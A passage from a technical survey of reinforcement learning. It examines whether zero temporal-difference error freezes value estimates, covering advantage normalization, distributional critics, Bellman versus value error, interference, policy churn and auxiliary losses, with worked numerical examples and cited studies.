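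The division matters more for the freezing argument because it magnifies small errors. Advantages of 0, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.002 normalize to the same four numbers as before. Even rounding errors can sustain the policy update. Computers that store numbers in 32 bits round values near 40 by up to about two millionths. Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this constant is commonly about a hundred times smaller than the rounding error, so normalization would enlarge pure rounding errors to ordinary size. Conversely, if every advantage in a batch is exactly 5, all the normalized advantages are zero and the policy term vanishes, although the critic is wrong about every sample.

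*SeeUPO* (2026) partly defends normalization. Normalization applies the same two constants to the whole batch, so it doesn't change which policy best satisfies the update's objective. But training usually takes a gradient step toward that policy instead of moving all the way to it, and dividing by a small standard deviation makes the step larger.

Qi and colleagues tested this effect under conditions close to those in premise 1. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve, so a sound method should approach a perfect score. With normalization, the advantages grew in magnitude as the model approached that score. Without it, the advantages stayed small, training reward was comparable, and accuracy on a separate mathematics competition was better. Omitting normalization helped only modestly on a set of about 40,000 problems, which Qi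 and colleagues attribute to incomplete convergence. An earlier study cited in the PPO guide found that normalization made little difference to performance. The two results are compatible because normalization does the most harm when there is little left to learn.

### Critics that predict a distribution

Some critics assign a probability to each return in a fixed list instead of predicting only the average return. Training moves these probabilities toward a target distribution built from the reward and the prediction for the next state. The value estimate is the average of the predicted distribution. According to *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such critics have recently become widely used in agents that learn from stored data.

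A critic that predicts a distribution of returns can have the correct average even when the distribution is wrong. Suppose the last step in cliffworld always gives a reward of 50, and the critic assigns probabilities of 50%, 20%, 10% and 20% to returns of 0, 50, 100 and 150. The average is 50, so the ordinary TD error is zero. But the target puts all the probability on 50, so training raises the logit for 50 and lowers the other three. With a learning rate of 0.1 applied directly to the logits, one update improves the distribution but moves the average to about 50.8, which makes the value estimate wrong. Further training on the same step would bring the average back to 50.

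In *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019) proved that in many tabular and linear settings, the average of the predicted return distribution follows exactly the same path as an ordinary value estimate, so it doesn't change when the ordinary error is zero. One such setting is a linear model that learns cumulative probabilities, the chance that the return is at or below each level. The average and the ordinary estimate can diverge when training adjusts the individual probabilities directly, or when the model is nonlinear, as every deep network is.

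Experiments by Lyle and colleagues fit the theory. On a 12-by-12 grid, the cumulative method performed identically to ordinary Q-learning when both used the same random seed. With deep networks on two classic control tasks, a distributional agent generally learned better than an ordinary one. They concluded that much of the benefit comes from better learning in the network's earlier layers, which means the distributional loss shapes features that other predictions share.

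### Zero error with wrong values

*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) compares the Bellman error with the value error. The Bellman error is the average TD error over everything that can follow a given state and action. The value error is the difference between the estimated value and the true value.

The Bellman error at one step equals the value error there minus γ times the average value error at the next step. Value errors in the same direction therefore largely cancel. If every estimate is 100 too high and γ = 0.99, the Bellman error is 1 everywhere. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, with this γ, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

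A Bellman error of exactly zero for every state and action guarantees correct values. Real agents have only a finite set of transitions, and their estimates can be wrong even when the error on all of those transitions is zero. Suppose all rewards are 0, so all true values are 0, and the data contain a single step from one state to another. With γ = 0.9, estimates of 90 for the first state and 100 for the second give a TD error of 0 + 0.9 × 100 − 90 = 0. Any other pair in the same ratio also gives zero error. Training on this step alone would never change these false estimates, and the agent could discover the mistake only by acting in the second state.

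Fujimoto and colleagues tested this in practice by training networks to evaluate expert policies for simulated robots, using data from increasingly noisy versions of the same experts. One method, Bellman residual minimization, reduces the Bellman error directly by adjusting both the prediction and the target. On the humanoid robot, its mean squared Bellman error fell from 1.11 with the expert's data to 0.07 with the noisiest data, while its value error rose from 6% to 63% of the average true value. Fitted Q-evaluation, which uses frozen targets, had a mean squared Bellman error of 484 on the noisiest data but a value error of only 10%.

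Ordinary agents are closer to fitted Q-evaluation because they also treat the target as fixed during an update. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a small error is a poor sign of accuracy, but weaker evidence that ordinary agents often reach zero error with inaccurate values. Fujimoto and colleagues also found a strong correlation between the two errors when they compared value functions from the same method on the expert's own data.

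Something similar happens with language models. Qi and colleagues trained a critic on targets that partly consisted of its own earlier predictions. The critic soon matched those targets almost perfectly, but this mainly showed that its predictions were consistent with one another, and the policy's training remained unstable. Training the critic on the final reward instead made the policy's training faster and more stable.

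### Zero on every sample

The strictest reading of premise 1 requires zero error on every sample in every batch, with targets computed by the current network. Errors from later steps are then also zero, so normalization cannot magnify them. If the designer subtracts a KL penalty from the reward, the errors must be zero when computed with the penalized reward.

A Q-table can reach zero temporal-difference error in cliffworld because moves and rewards are predictable and each action in each state has its own entry. The target uses the value of the best next action, so an exploratory move doesn't cause error by itself.

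An actor-critic agent has more trouble reaching zero error, because a softmax policy gives every action a nonzero probability. If the agent in the first example takes the better action 99% of the time, the correct value is 0.995, and the errors are +0.005 for that action and −0.495 for the other. The bounded critic that Qi and colleagues recommend cannot reach zero error even with a perfect policy. Its formula keeps every prediction strictly between 0 and 1, so a correct answer always earns slightly more reward than predicted.

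Fujimoto and colleagues ran their experiments in nearly ideal conditions, with predictable simulators, a fixed deterministic policy, and a method that minimized the error directly. Even so, with data from the expert itself, the mean squared Bellman error on test transitions was below 0.01 for only one of the five robots and reached 2.54 for another. With fitted Q-evaluation, it ranged from 0.05 to 46.

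Exact zeros are common when a language model trains without a critic, because every advantage is zero when all the answers in a group are correct. If the model solves a problem 99% of the time and generates 16 answers each time it sees the problem, all 16 are correct about 85% of the time. In the other 15% of cases, at least one answer is wrong, and all 16 advantages are nonzero.

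## How updates on other situations change a correct prediction

In the earlier two-parameter example, an update on one state also changed the estimate for the next. Researchers call this effect interference and have measured it in deep networks. It violates the assumption, made in the local version of the freezing argument, that updates on other situations do not change a correct prediction.

### How far a correct prediction moves

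Suppose V(s) is correct and training takes one step on some other state, u. This can be any state the agent visits, not only the one that follows s. The step changes the parameters by

Δθ = ηδ(u)∇V(u)

Multiplying each rate in ∇V(s) by the change in that parameter and adding the results gives the change in V(s):

ΔV(s) ≈ ηδ(u) × [∇V(s) · ∇V(u)]

This is exact for a linear model and a first-order approximation for a deep network, where it omits terms that scale with the square of the step. The quantity in brackets is the inner product of the two gradients, known as the neural tangent kernel, k(s,u). It is large when the two predictions depend strongly on the same parameters in the same way.

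The formula does not include the error at s, so an update at u can change V(s) even when V(s) is correct. If the kernel is positive, V(s) moves in the same direction as V(u). If it is negative, V(s) moves in the opposite direction, and if it is zero, V(s) does not change. In a table, the kernel between any two different entries is zero, which is why the local version works there.

A model with two weights shows the effect. State A has features (1, 0), state B has features (0.6, 0.8), and the weights are (1, 0). V(A) is 1, which is correct. V(B) is 0.6, but its true value is 0 because the episode always ends there without a reward, so the error at B is −0.6. With a step size of 0.5, one update on B adds 0.5 × (−0.6) × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.18, −0.24), and the weights become (0.82, −0.24). V(B) falls to 0.3, halfway to its true value. V(A) falls to 0.82, so A now has an error of 0.18. The formula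 gives the same change in V(A), since the kernel is 0.6 and 0.5 × (−0.6) × 0.6 = −0.18.

The model can represent both values, since weights of (1, −0.75) would give V(A) = 1 and V(B) = 0. To reach these weights without changing V(A), the update on B would have to change only the second weight, but B's gradient also includes the first.

Updates can interfere in more ways in deep networks. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (Lan, Vasan and Mahmood, 2025) derives the kernel for a network with one layer of hidden units, each of which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a curve called an activation function. The kernel has two parts. One depends on how much the units' outputs for the two states overlap, and the other on how much the slopes of their activation functions overlap. Having each state activate only a few units, a common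 remedy for interference, shrinks the first part but not necessarily the second. The tanh function, for example, is steepest where its output is zero, so a unit that currently contributes nothing to V(s) can still change V(s) after an update.

*Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) proves that the kernel of an infinitely wide network stays constant during TD training, even as the batches and targets change. The order and choice of batches still affect the values the network ends up with. In real networks, training changes the kernel, so interference can grow or weaken as the agent learns.

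### Changes in the preferred action

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how much a single update changes what an agent would do, using agents that normally take the action with the highest Q-value. They drew states from the replay buffer and counted how often the current network and a copy one update older gave the highest Q-value to different actions. They ran each of 15 Atari games three times.

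Each update to DoubleDQN, a refinement of the deep Q-network, changed the preferred action in about 9% of states. In R2D2, a larger agent with a memory, each update changed it in about 6%. Each DoubleDQN update used only 32 transitions from a buffer of a million, so it trained directly on a tiny fraction of the states it could affect. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three inventors of the deep Q-network, how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states. The median guess was 1,000, but the answer is roughly one. Over the 10 million updates of a full training run, the preferred action in an average state changes about a million times.

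Most of this churn does not improve the policy. Late in training on Pong, when the score had flattened and play was arguably optimal, each update still changed the agent's preferred action in about 5% of states. Momentum from earlier gradients cannot explain these changes, because DoubleDQN's optimizer did not use momentum.

To find the cause of churn, Schaul and colleagues trained DoubleDQN normally on five games for 50 million frames and then changed one part of the setup at a time. They first fixed the data, so that the agent's changing behavior no longer affected what it trained on, and churn stayed high. They then replaced the bootstrapped targets with the returns that had followed each state, so that the targets no longer moved with the network, and churn was similar. It fell sharply only when they froze part of the network and trained a linear model on top. Their explanation is that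 churn requires both a network in which any update can affect every state and a noisy learning process.

The churn is evidence that errors in some situations keep changing the estimates for others, which bears only on the local version of the freezing argument. These experiments do not test the global version. In the second test, the targets were noisy returns, so even the best possible predictions would have left errors. In the other tests, nothing would have kept changing a network's preferences once it had no errors left and no momentum.

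The 10% figure needs careful interpretation even for the local version, because Schaul and colleagues counted all sampled states, not just the fully predicted ones, and because a tiny change in value can switch the preferred action when two actions are nearly tied. An algorithm that widens the gap between the best and second-best actions reduced churn substantially. On Catch, a toy game in which the agent moves a paddle under a falling ball, late changes were concentrated in states where every action was equally good, and changes to critical actions became steadily rarer. In Atari, though, most switches were not between equivalent actions. In one Pong experiment without random exploration, churn eventually seemed to decay, possibly because a skilled agent that never makes random moves plays much the same game every time and has few errors left to correct.

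Churn affects what agents do. DoubleDQN normally explores by choosing a random action 1% of the time. Without these random actions, it still learned well in many games, because the action it rated highest changed so often that it tried different actions anyway. But when Schaul and colleagues also had it choose actions using an old copy of the network, refreshed only every 120,000 frames, performance collapsed in most games.

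Small changes in Q-values should affect an agent less if it picks actions with a softmax than if it always takes the action with the highest value. A softmax agent can divide its Q-values by a temperature before applying the softmax. If no Q-value in a state then changes by more than Δ, the KL divergence between the old and new policies in that state is at most 2Δ divided by the temperature. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) prove this bound in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* and use it to compare separately trained agents, but the same mathematics applies to one agent before and after an update. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action has no such bound, because even a very small change can switch its choice between two nearly tied actions.

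### Measuring lost accuracy

Other researchers have measured interference in the value estimates themselves. Their measures differ in ways that matter for states the agent already predicts correctly.

In *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020) take the dot product of the gradients of the two states' losses. For squared TD error, this reduces to the product of the two errors and the kernel. When it is positive, a small step on one state also reduces the loss at the other. It is zero whenever either state is fully predicted. In the two-weight example it is zero for A and B even though V(A) falls by 0.18, because squared error is flat at its minimum and a small change in V(A) barely raises the loss. Bengio and colleagues also measured the kernel on its own, which is more useful for the freezing argument. In this example the kernel is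 0.6 whatever the errors are.

*Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares squared TD errors before and after an update. At A, the squared error rises from 0 to about 0.03, so the comparison detects the damage. To score a whole update, however, the paper averages over many stored transitions and counts only a net increase. In the example, the average over A and B falls from 0.18 to about 0.06 because B improves more than A worsens, so the update scores zero. An agent could therefore have a low interference score while losing accuracy in situations it had mastered.

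Liu and colleagues trained 360 agents with a target network and 360 without one on two small control problems, balancing a pole and swinging up a hanging arm. They kept each policy fixed while learning its values, to separate interference from changes in behavior. Networks with wider hidden layers tended to have more interference, and target networks reduced it. Among the agents with target networks, those with more interference fell further below their own best performance. Many of the agents without target networks never learned well enough for the measure to be very informative.

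The paper's clearest demonstration uses two rooms, each a 20-by-20 grid. The agent must reach the bottom right corner in the first room and the top left corner in the second. Its input includes the room number, so it can always tell the rooms apart. A deep Q-network trained in the first room for a third of the run and then moved to the second. Its performance in the first room collapsed, although nothing in that room had changed. A linear agent with separate features for each room, and therefore a kernel of zero between them, kept its performance. For an agent that had learned the first room well, this collapse is the plainest example of the local version failing.

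The effect of network size is less settled. Bengio and colleagues found a smaller kernel in larger networks trained with TD learning. This seems to contradict the result of Liu and colleagues, though the kernel measures all influence of one state on another, while the interference score measures only net harm. Schaul and colleagues found that widening the network on Catch raised churn in one version of their agent and lowered it in another.

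### Feedback between values and policy

Schaul and colleagues had only a preliminary result for agents with separate actors and critics. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, found churn in widely used agents of this kind, namely PPO, TD3 and SAC. They distinguish two kinds of change outside the batch: value churn, in the critic's estimates, and policy churn, in the actor's choices. Each depends on the kernel of the network in which it occurs.

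Changes in the critic and the actor can reinforce each other. Suppose an update on one state lowers the critic's estimate for the best action in another. The actor then learns to prefer a different action there, and because its parameters are also shared across states, its choices change in other states too. The critic's targets depend on the actor's next action, so they change as well. This creates new TD errors in states the critic had predicted correctly, and correcting them causes more value churn. Tang and Berseth call this cycle the chain effect. Through it, a correct prediction can become wrong even when the situation's rewards and the rules of the environment stay the same.

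In TD3 the cycle can start without any TD error. TD3 controls continuous quantities, such as the force on a robot's joint, and its actor learns by shifting each action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate, not from TD error. A critic could predict the results of a poor action perfectly and still give a higher estimate for a slightly different action, and the actor would move toward that action. Premise 2 of the freezing argument, that training changes parameters only in proportion to TD error, is therefore false for this actor even without weight decay or any other extra term.

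PPO is designed to prevent large policy changes, but churn can still cause them. The algorithm gives no further incentive to change an action's probability once it has moved by more than a set proportion, often 20%. This limit applies only to samples in the current batch. Updates on other states can still push the probability past the limit, even in states from earlier batches where it had stayed within it.

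To reduce churn, Tang and Berseth add a penalty called CHAIN. At each step they draw a second batch of states and penalize the difference between the network's current outputs on it and its outputs one update earlier. Ideally they would penalize the change that the coming update will cause, but the updated parameters do not exist yet, so they use the change from the last update instead.

The penalty reduced churn in every type of agent Tang and Berseth tried, and scores usually improved. DoubleDQN did better on simplified Atari games, and PPO did better on most of the robot-control tasks. The benefit was often large in big networks. When PPO's networks were made four times wider, the average return on a simulated four-legged robot was 3,014 without the penalty and 4,917 with it. For TD3 and SAC, limiting policy churn often helped, while limiting value churn made only a slight difference.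 Tang and Berseth suggest that target networks were already limiting the value churn, which fits what Liu and colleagues found.

Higher scores are only indirect evidence that interference did harm, because the penalty has other effects. A follow-up study, *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), found that in agents that face one task after another, reducing churn also adjusts the effective step size of ordinary training. Some of the improvement may come from this adjustment.

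### Interference over the course of training

If interference faded as an agent learned, the local version might become approximately true for a mature agent. There is some evidence that interference does fade. In *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) take one training step on each of a set of transitions, starting from the same network each time, and record how the step changes the value of every state in the set. The results form a grid with one row per step. In a table, each step changes only its own state, so every row is different, while in a model with a single parameter, all the rows have the same pattern. The update rank is the number of independent patterns in the rows, and a high rank suggests that the network stores states separately.

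In deep Q-networks trained on Atari games with frequent rewards, the update rank rose well above that of an untrained network, and the grids came to resemble those of a lookup table. Without reward, the rank stayed low.

Their explanation begins with the order in which TD learning corrects errors. When values are stored in a table, errors that alternate in sign from one state to the next disappear quickly, while an error that is the same in every state disappears slowly because it largely cancels out of the TD error. With γ = 0.99, the alternating errors can shrink about 200 times as fast as the uniform one. Early training therefore pushes a network to fit sharp differences between neighboring states, which teaches it to treat those states separately.

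Bengio and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by measuring, on three Atari games, how an update on one moment changed the loss at moments up to 30 steps earlier or later. When a network learned by copying a trained agent's values, an update also improved the predictions for nearby moments, especially those within about 10 steps. With Q-learning the improvement was more than ten times smaller, and with two of the optimizers nearby predictions got slightly worse. They suspect bootstrapping is responsible. Its targets fluctuate, so adjacent moments often have errors of opposite sign, and an update that improves the prediction for one worsens it for the other.

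But some interference can remain, even when the update rank is high. If A and B in the two-weight example both had errors, their update rank would be 2, the same as in a table, but an update on either state would still move the other's value 60% as much as its own. Bengio and colleagues found that the kernel settled at a constant level after the first few rounds of training. Churn declined late in training in R2D2, but Schaul and colleagues saw no such decline in DoubleDQN.

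Churn can get worse over a sequence of tasks. Tang and colleagues found that as agents lost plasticity, the ability to keep learning new tasks, the rank of the kernel matrix gradually fell. This matrix contains the kernel for every pair of sampled states. As its rank fell, states that had separate gradients came to share them, and churn grew. Limiting churn helped prevent the fall in rank, and the resulting method, C-CHAIN, improved learning.

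This decline does not happen everywhere. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compares standard agents with ones trained by neuroevolution, which improves networks by testing random variations of them. None of the neuroevolution methods lost kernel rank. PPO lost it on small mazes but not in most other settings, and a version of PPO that resets inactive units lost it on the mazes and on two control tasks. In the mazes, every method's rank also changed with the size of the room, because a random walk in the larger room passes through fewer distinct views. The measured rank therefore depends partly on which states the researchers sample, so a change in it does not always mean the network has changed.

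### The value of shared parameters

The sharing that causes interference also lets an agent handle situations it has never seen. Lyle and colleagues point out that an agent can generalize to a new observation only if training on other observations changes its response to that one. Suppose a cliffworld agent slips on one square near the edge and lowers its value estimate for that square. If the other squares along the edge are just as slippery, lowering their estimates too makes those estimates more accurate. Interference is harmful only when the network treats two situations as more alike than they are. In the earlier example, the kernel of 0.6 would have helped if A had also been overvalued.

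Lyle and colleagues found that policies generalize more between states than critics do. On a set of games with randomly generated levels, a critic trained only on TD errors had a higher update rank early in training than networks that received updates from the policy. They then trained new networks to imitate finished policies, which avoids TD targets. In Atari, the new networks were more likely than the policies they imitated to keep choosing the same action when the researchers added noise to the image. In several of the games with random levels, they also scored better on levels they had never played.

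Methods for reducing interference are therefore designed to limit it to situations that really are similar. Lan and colleagues use a bell-shaped activation function called "elephant", whose output and slope are both close to zero outside a narrow range of inputs. This deals with both parts of the kernel. In one test, they trained networks to reproduce a sine curve and then changed the correct answer at one point from −1 to −1.5. An ordinary network learned the new answer, but its whole curve moved. With the elephant function, the change stayed mostly near that point.

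The function also helped the deep Q-network and its improved version, Rainbow, across 10 Atari games. In the deep Q-network, the gradients of different samples stayed nearly independent throughout training. But the best width for the bell ranged from about 0.1 in one game to 1.2 in another. Widening the bell spreads what the network learns to more situations but protects old predictions less, and Lan and colleagues have no general rule for choosing the width.

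Liu and colleagues tried to train the network to resist interference. Their method looks for parameters from which several more updates would leave errors low across the stored data. On the pole and arm problems, without target networks, it reduced interference and made learning more stable. Using batches 10 to 40 times larger was much less effective and in two cases increased interference. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* proposes a more recent design, InterpLayers, which mixes the output of a learned pathway with that of a fixed pathway that has no parameters to change.

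None of these methods makes a network behave exactly like a table. Lan and colleagues prove that the kernel between sufficiently different inputs is zero, but only in the limit where the sides of the bell become vertical. In practice they use gentler slopes, and by design, an update on one situation still changes the predictions for similar ones.

### When no sampled error remains

For a batch of n samples, the change in V(s) is approximately

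ΔV(s) ≈ (η/n) × [δ(u₁)k(s,u₁) + δ(u₂)k(s,u₂) + … + δ(uₙ)k(s,uₙ)]

If every error in the batch is zero, the sum is zero, however large the kernels are. Interference can only spread the effect of an existing error from one state to others. It therefore refutes the local version of the freezing argument in any ordinary network, but not the global version. Updates from objectives other than reward also spread through the shared parameters, and these updates need no TD error.

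The weights stop changing once the error is zero on every state that training samples, even if predictions for other states are wrong. If training in the two-weight example used B alone, the error there would halve with each step and the weights would approach (0.64, −0.48), where V(B) is correct and updates stop. V(A), which was correct at the start, would be left at the wrong value of 0.64.

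## Auxiliary losses that reshape shared features

An auxiliary loss is a training objective other than predicting or earning the task reward, such as predicting the next camera image, the network's own future features, or the returns from a made-up reward. Designers add such losses because reward is often too rare to train a large network well. In the usual arrangement, described in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one part of the network, the encoder, turns an observation into a list of numbers called features. Several output layers, called heads, each compute a different prediction from those features, and the error of every head passes back into the encoder. An auxiliary head can therefore change the features that the value head uses, even in a situation whose value the agent already predicts perfectly.

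### How a feature change moves a value estimate

Let φ(s) be the features of state s, and suppose the value head multiplies them by a list of weights w:

V(s) = w · φ(s)

If TD error δ(s) is the only training signal and training can adjust the features φ(s) directly, one step with learning rate η changes φ(s) by ηδ(s)w and the output weights w by ηδ(s)φ(s). Both changes are proportional to δ(s), so both are zero when it is zero. *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning* (Tang and Munos, 2023) derives the average update in this form. It also proves that if the agent makes every transition equally often in both directions, small steps of this kind never increase a weighted measure of the value error.

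An auxiliary gradient comes with no such guarantee. Suppose a second head with weights u has to match a target y, and its error is e = y − u · φ(s). With a squared loss of weight κ, one step on the features gives

Δφ(s) = ηκe u

ΔV(s) = ηκe (w · u)

δ does not appear in either line. V(s) changes whenever e and w · u are both nonzero, even if training leaves w alone.

Suppose a cliffworld agent is next to the goal, where its next step always earns 50 and ends the episode. The state's features are (5, 10) and the value weights w are (4, 3), so V(s) = 20 + 30 = 50 and δ = 0. The side task is to predict the brightness of the next image. The brightness head has weights (1, 0), so it predicts 5. The true brightness is 3, so e = −2. With ηκ = 0.1, the features change by 0.1 × (−2) × (1, 0) = (−0.2, 0), and V(s) falls to 4 × 4.8 + 3 × 10 = 49.2. The agent's next visit to this state will produce a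 TD error of 0.8, even though the update used no information about reward.

The same brightness error can also leave V(s) unchanged. A brightness head with weights u = (−0.6, 0.8) would also predict 5. The features would move to (5.12, 9.84), but V(s) would stay at 50 because w · u = −2.4 + 2.4 = 0. The effects of two auxiliary losses on V(s) can also cancel. In the first version, a second task that raised the second feature by about 0.27 would bring V(s) back to 50. The errors on both tasks vary from state to state, so a cancellation in one state may not occur in the next.

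With many features, most directions have little effect on the value. In a layer of 512 features, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with w. Auxiliary gradients are not random, however. *BeJEPA* (2026), which trains a simulated humanoid, measured the angle between the gradients of two prediction losses on a shared encoder, one for the body's immediate physical response and one for its longer-term behavior. The average cosine stayed positive in every logged interval, and both errors settled at low values, so losses that share an encoder do not have to conflict. But when δ is zero, the value gradient is also zero and has no direction, so this kind of alignment cannot keep an auxiliary update from changing a correct value estimate.

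Auxiliary updates can stop, as they could in the brightness example once the features reached (3, 12.67), where both heads would have zero error. They would soon resume if the light flickered at random, or if the target kept changing, as it can when a network predicts its own future features. In a real encoder, an auxiliary step on one state can also disturb the value estimates of other states, as TD updates do.

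### From UNREAL to world models

An early example is UNREAL, which Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*. It adds three objectives to an actor-critic agent, and all three train the image-processing layers that the agent uses to act.

- In pixel control, the agent divides the screen into a grid and learns how to change the pixels in each cell as much as possible. It never acts on what it learns this way.
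- In reward prediction, the agent sees three recent frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Half of its training examples end in a reward, however rare rewards are in the game.
- In value replay, the critic trains again on stored experience.

Only pixel control is strictly auxiliary, because value replay and reward prediction both concern the task reward. Value replay adds nothing once the value errors on the stored experience are zero. Reward prediction is a classification task whose loss reaches zero only if the network assigns probability 1 to the correct class, so it can continue to change the features when δ is zero. Pixel control uses Q-learning with a reward based on pixel changes, so it has its own TD errors. These can be nonzero even when an agent predicts every point in a game perfectly, because it can still misjudge how much its next move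 will change one corner of the screen.

On a set of three-dimensional mazes, UNREAL averaged 87% of expert human performance, against 54% for the same agent without the additions, and it learned about ten times as fast. Jaderberg and colleagues note that UNREAL's shared features continue to develop without task reward. They also say that training the reward predictor on a disproportionate number of rewarding events does not bias the value function. It does not bias the critic's training targets, but it can still shift the critic's estimates, because they depend on the shared features.

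Many current agents train their features by learning a world model, which predicts what will follow each action. The planning agent MuZero originally trained its model without a separate feature-prediction loss. According to *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025), several later agents add such losses, which let the model learn how the environment works before the value estimates are accurate. This helps when rewards are sparse. The encoder loss in *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) has three terms, which train the current features to predict the reward, to predict the next state's features, and to be more informative about those next features.

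These losses are likely to improve value estimates overall. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, for a linear value function, the value error is bounded by the error in the reward and dynamics predictions. This bound applies only to the final solution, so a single auxiliary step could still disturb an estimate that is already right.

*VIGOR* (2026) describes a disturbance of this kind. Its method trains an agent on altered copies of each image to help it cope with changes in a scene's appearance. One encoder feeds the world model, the Q-networks and the planner. A loss that makes the world model consistent across the copies can distort this encoder, and the distortion spreads through the agent's multistep predictions. The method counters this with another auxiliary loss that pulls the features of a heavily altered image toward those of a mildly altered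 one. Both sets of features come from the current encoder, so this loss keeps them close to each other but doesn't keep either set close to its earlier values.

### Policy and value objectives in one network

A similar conflict can arise in actor-critic agents without any side task, because the policy and value heads often share an encoder. Bista warns that when the critic's loss dominates, the shared features may become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy.

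*Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) introduces PPG, an agent designed to share features with less interference. PPG has separate policy and value networks, and the policy network has an extra value head used only to train features. Training alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, PPO updates the two networks separately over 32 rounds of play. In the auxiliary phase, the agent goes through the data from all those rounds six times and trains the extra head to predict value, which changes the policy network's features.

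Without a constraint, the auxiliary phase would also change the agent's behavior, because the policy head computes its logits from the same features and the calculation for V(s) applies to each logit. PPG therefore penalizes the KL divergence from the policy as it was when the phase began. The gradient of this penalty is zero until the policy has moved, so it can limit the change but not prevent it entirely. An exact critic would not stop these updates, because the extra head makes its own predictions and can have errors when the main value network has none.

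Cobbe and colleagues tested PPG on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. It needed less experience than a carefully tuned PPO agent in nearly every game. Performance suffered when auxiliary phases came too often, and they conjecture that each auxiliary phase interferes with the policy. They also tried a single shared network with a stop-gradient, which passes features forward but blocks the gradient on the way back. They used it to keep the value loss from changing the shared layers during the policy phase, and removed it during the auxiliary phase. This version did almost as well as two networks. Separating the policy and value networks completely made PPO worse on these games.

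In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation for why separation helps: the actor and critic need different information. When they trained PPO on Procgen with separate encoders, the actor's features carried 20% less information about which training level the agent was in than a shared encoder's features did, and the critic's carried 35% more. Ignoring the level helps an actor generalize, while a critic can use the level to predict the score. This explanation is compatible with interference, but it implies that no amount of balancing would make one set of features ideal for both.

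Separate policy and critic networks still affect each other through the advantage. If an auxiliary loss on the critic lowered V(s) from 50 to 49.2, as in the brightness example, the step to the goal would have an advantage of 0.8, and the policy network would change too. Garcin and colleagues found that some auxiliary losses improved the critic's predictions but biased the policy's updates enough that training may not reach the best policy.

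### What a stop-gradient leaves open

A stop-gradient can prevent the value loss from changing an encoder. Other updates can still change the encoder, which changes the inputs to the value head.

Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *For SALE*, addressed this problem with an agent called TD7. Its encoder learns only to predict the features of the next state, and no gradient from the critic or the policy reaches it. To give the critic stable inputs, TD7 feeds it features from an older copy of the encoder and refreshes that copy every 250 steps. Using the current encoder instead made a clear difference on only one of five simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper, where the average return fell from 3,361 to 2,262. Letting the value loss update the encoder was worse on all five. In these tests, changing features mostly did little harm, probably because the critic was still training and could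 adjust to them.

*Short-to-Long* (Che, Ivanovic and Pavone, 2026) uses stop-gradients between four value networks. The first has a discount factor of 0.75, the last has 0.99, and only the last chooses actions. Each later network adds the previous network's features to its own, but the stop-gradient prevents its loss from changing the previous network. Letting these gradients through lowered the average final score on 57 Atari games by about 0.10, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1. The full agent scored about 1.06.

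This design isolates the early networks from the last one, but the last network still depends on the early ones because their features are part of its input. The early networks predict returns over shorter horizons, so they can have errors when the last network has none, and correcting those errors can change the last network's values.

### Features that collapse without reward

In some games an agent can play for millions of frames without scoring. Predicting zero everywhere is then nearly correct, so the TD error becomes small. This looks like a natural test of the freezing argument, and some agents' features still change drastically.

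Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, analyzed the same linear model, V(s) = w · φ(s). With a single value head and no reward, the network can bring its value predictions to zero by shrinking w. The features then almost stop changing, because both δ and w are factors in their update.

When many heads with different fixed weights all predict the same value, however, the features can shrink to zero, because only zero features give zero under every set of weights. Lyle and Rowland prove that this happens in every state in the limit of infinitely many heads and very small steps. If the heads instead predict returns from many randomly generated rewards, called random cumulants, the features settle at nonzero values.

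Lyle and Rowland tested these ideas by adding different auxiliary tasks to DoubleDQN on five Atari games and a version of Pong without negative rewards. Random cumulants generally did well where rewards were sparse, especially in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring. Random cumulants also helped in games with frequent rewards, which the researchers had not expected, although training on Seaquest was unstable.

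Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, measured whether such changes make a network worse at learning, which they call capacity loss. In a test outside reinforcement learning, they trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and replaced the correct answers 30 times. Small networks fitted each new set of answers less well than the last, while networks with about a million parameters got better. They then trained saved copies of three kinds of Atari agent to match random targets. In most games, copies from later in training did modestly worse.

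Their second measure is feature rank. They put the features of 5,000 stored states in a matrix with one row per state, divide it by the square root of the number of states, and count the singular values above 0.01. This is roughly the number of independent directions in which the features are not negligible. A high rank means the network can assign different values to different states by changing only its last layer. If all the features are close to zero, the rank is zero.

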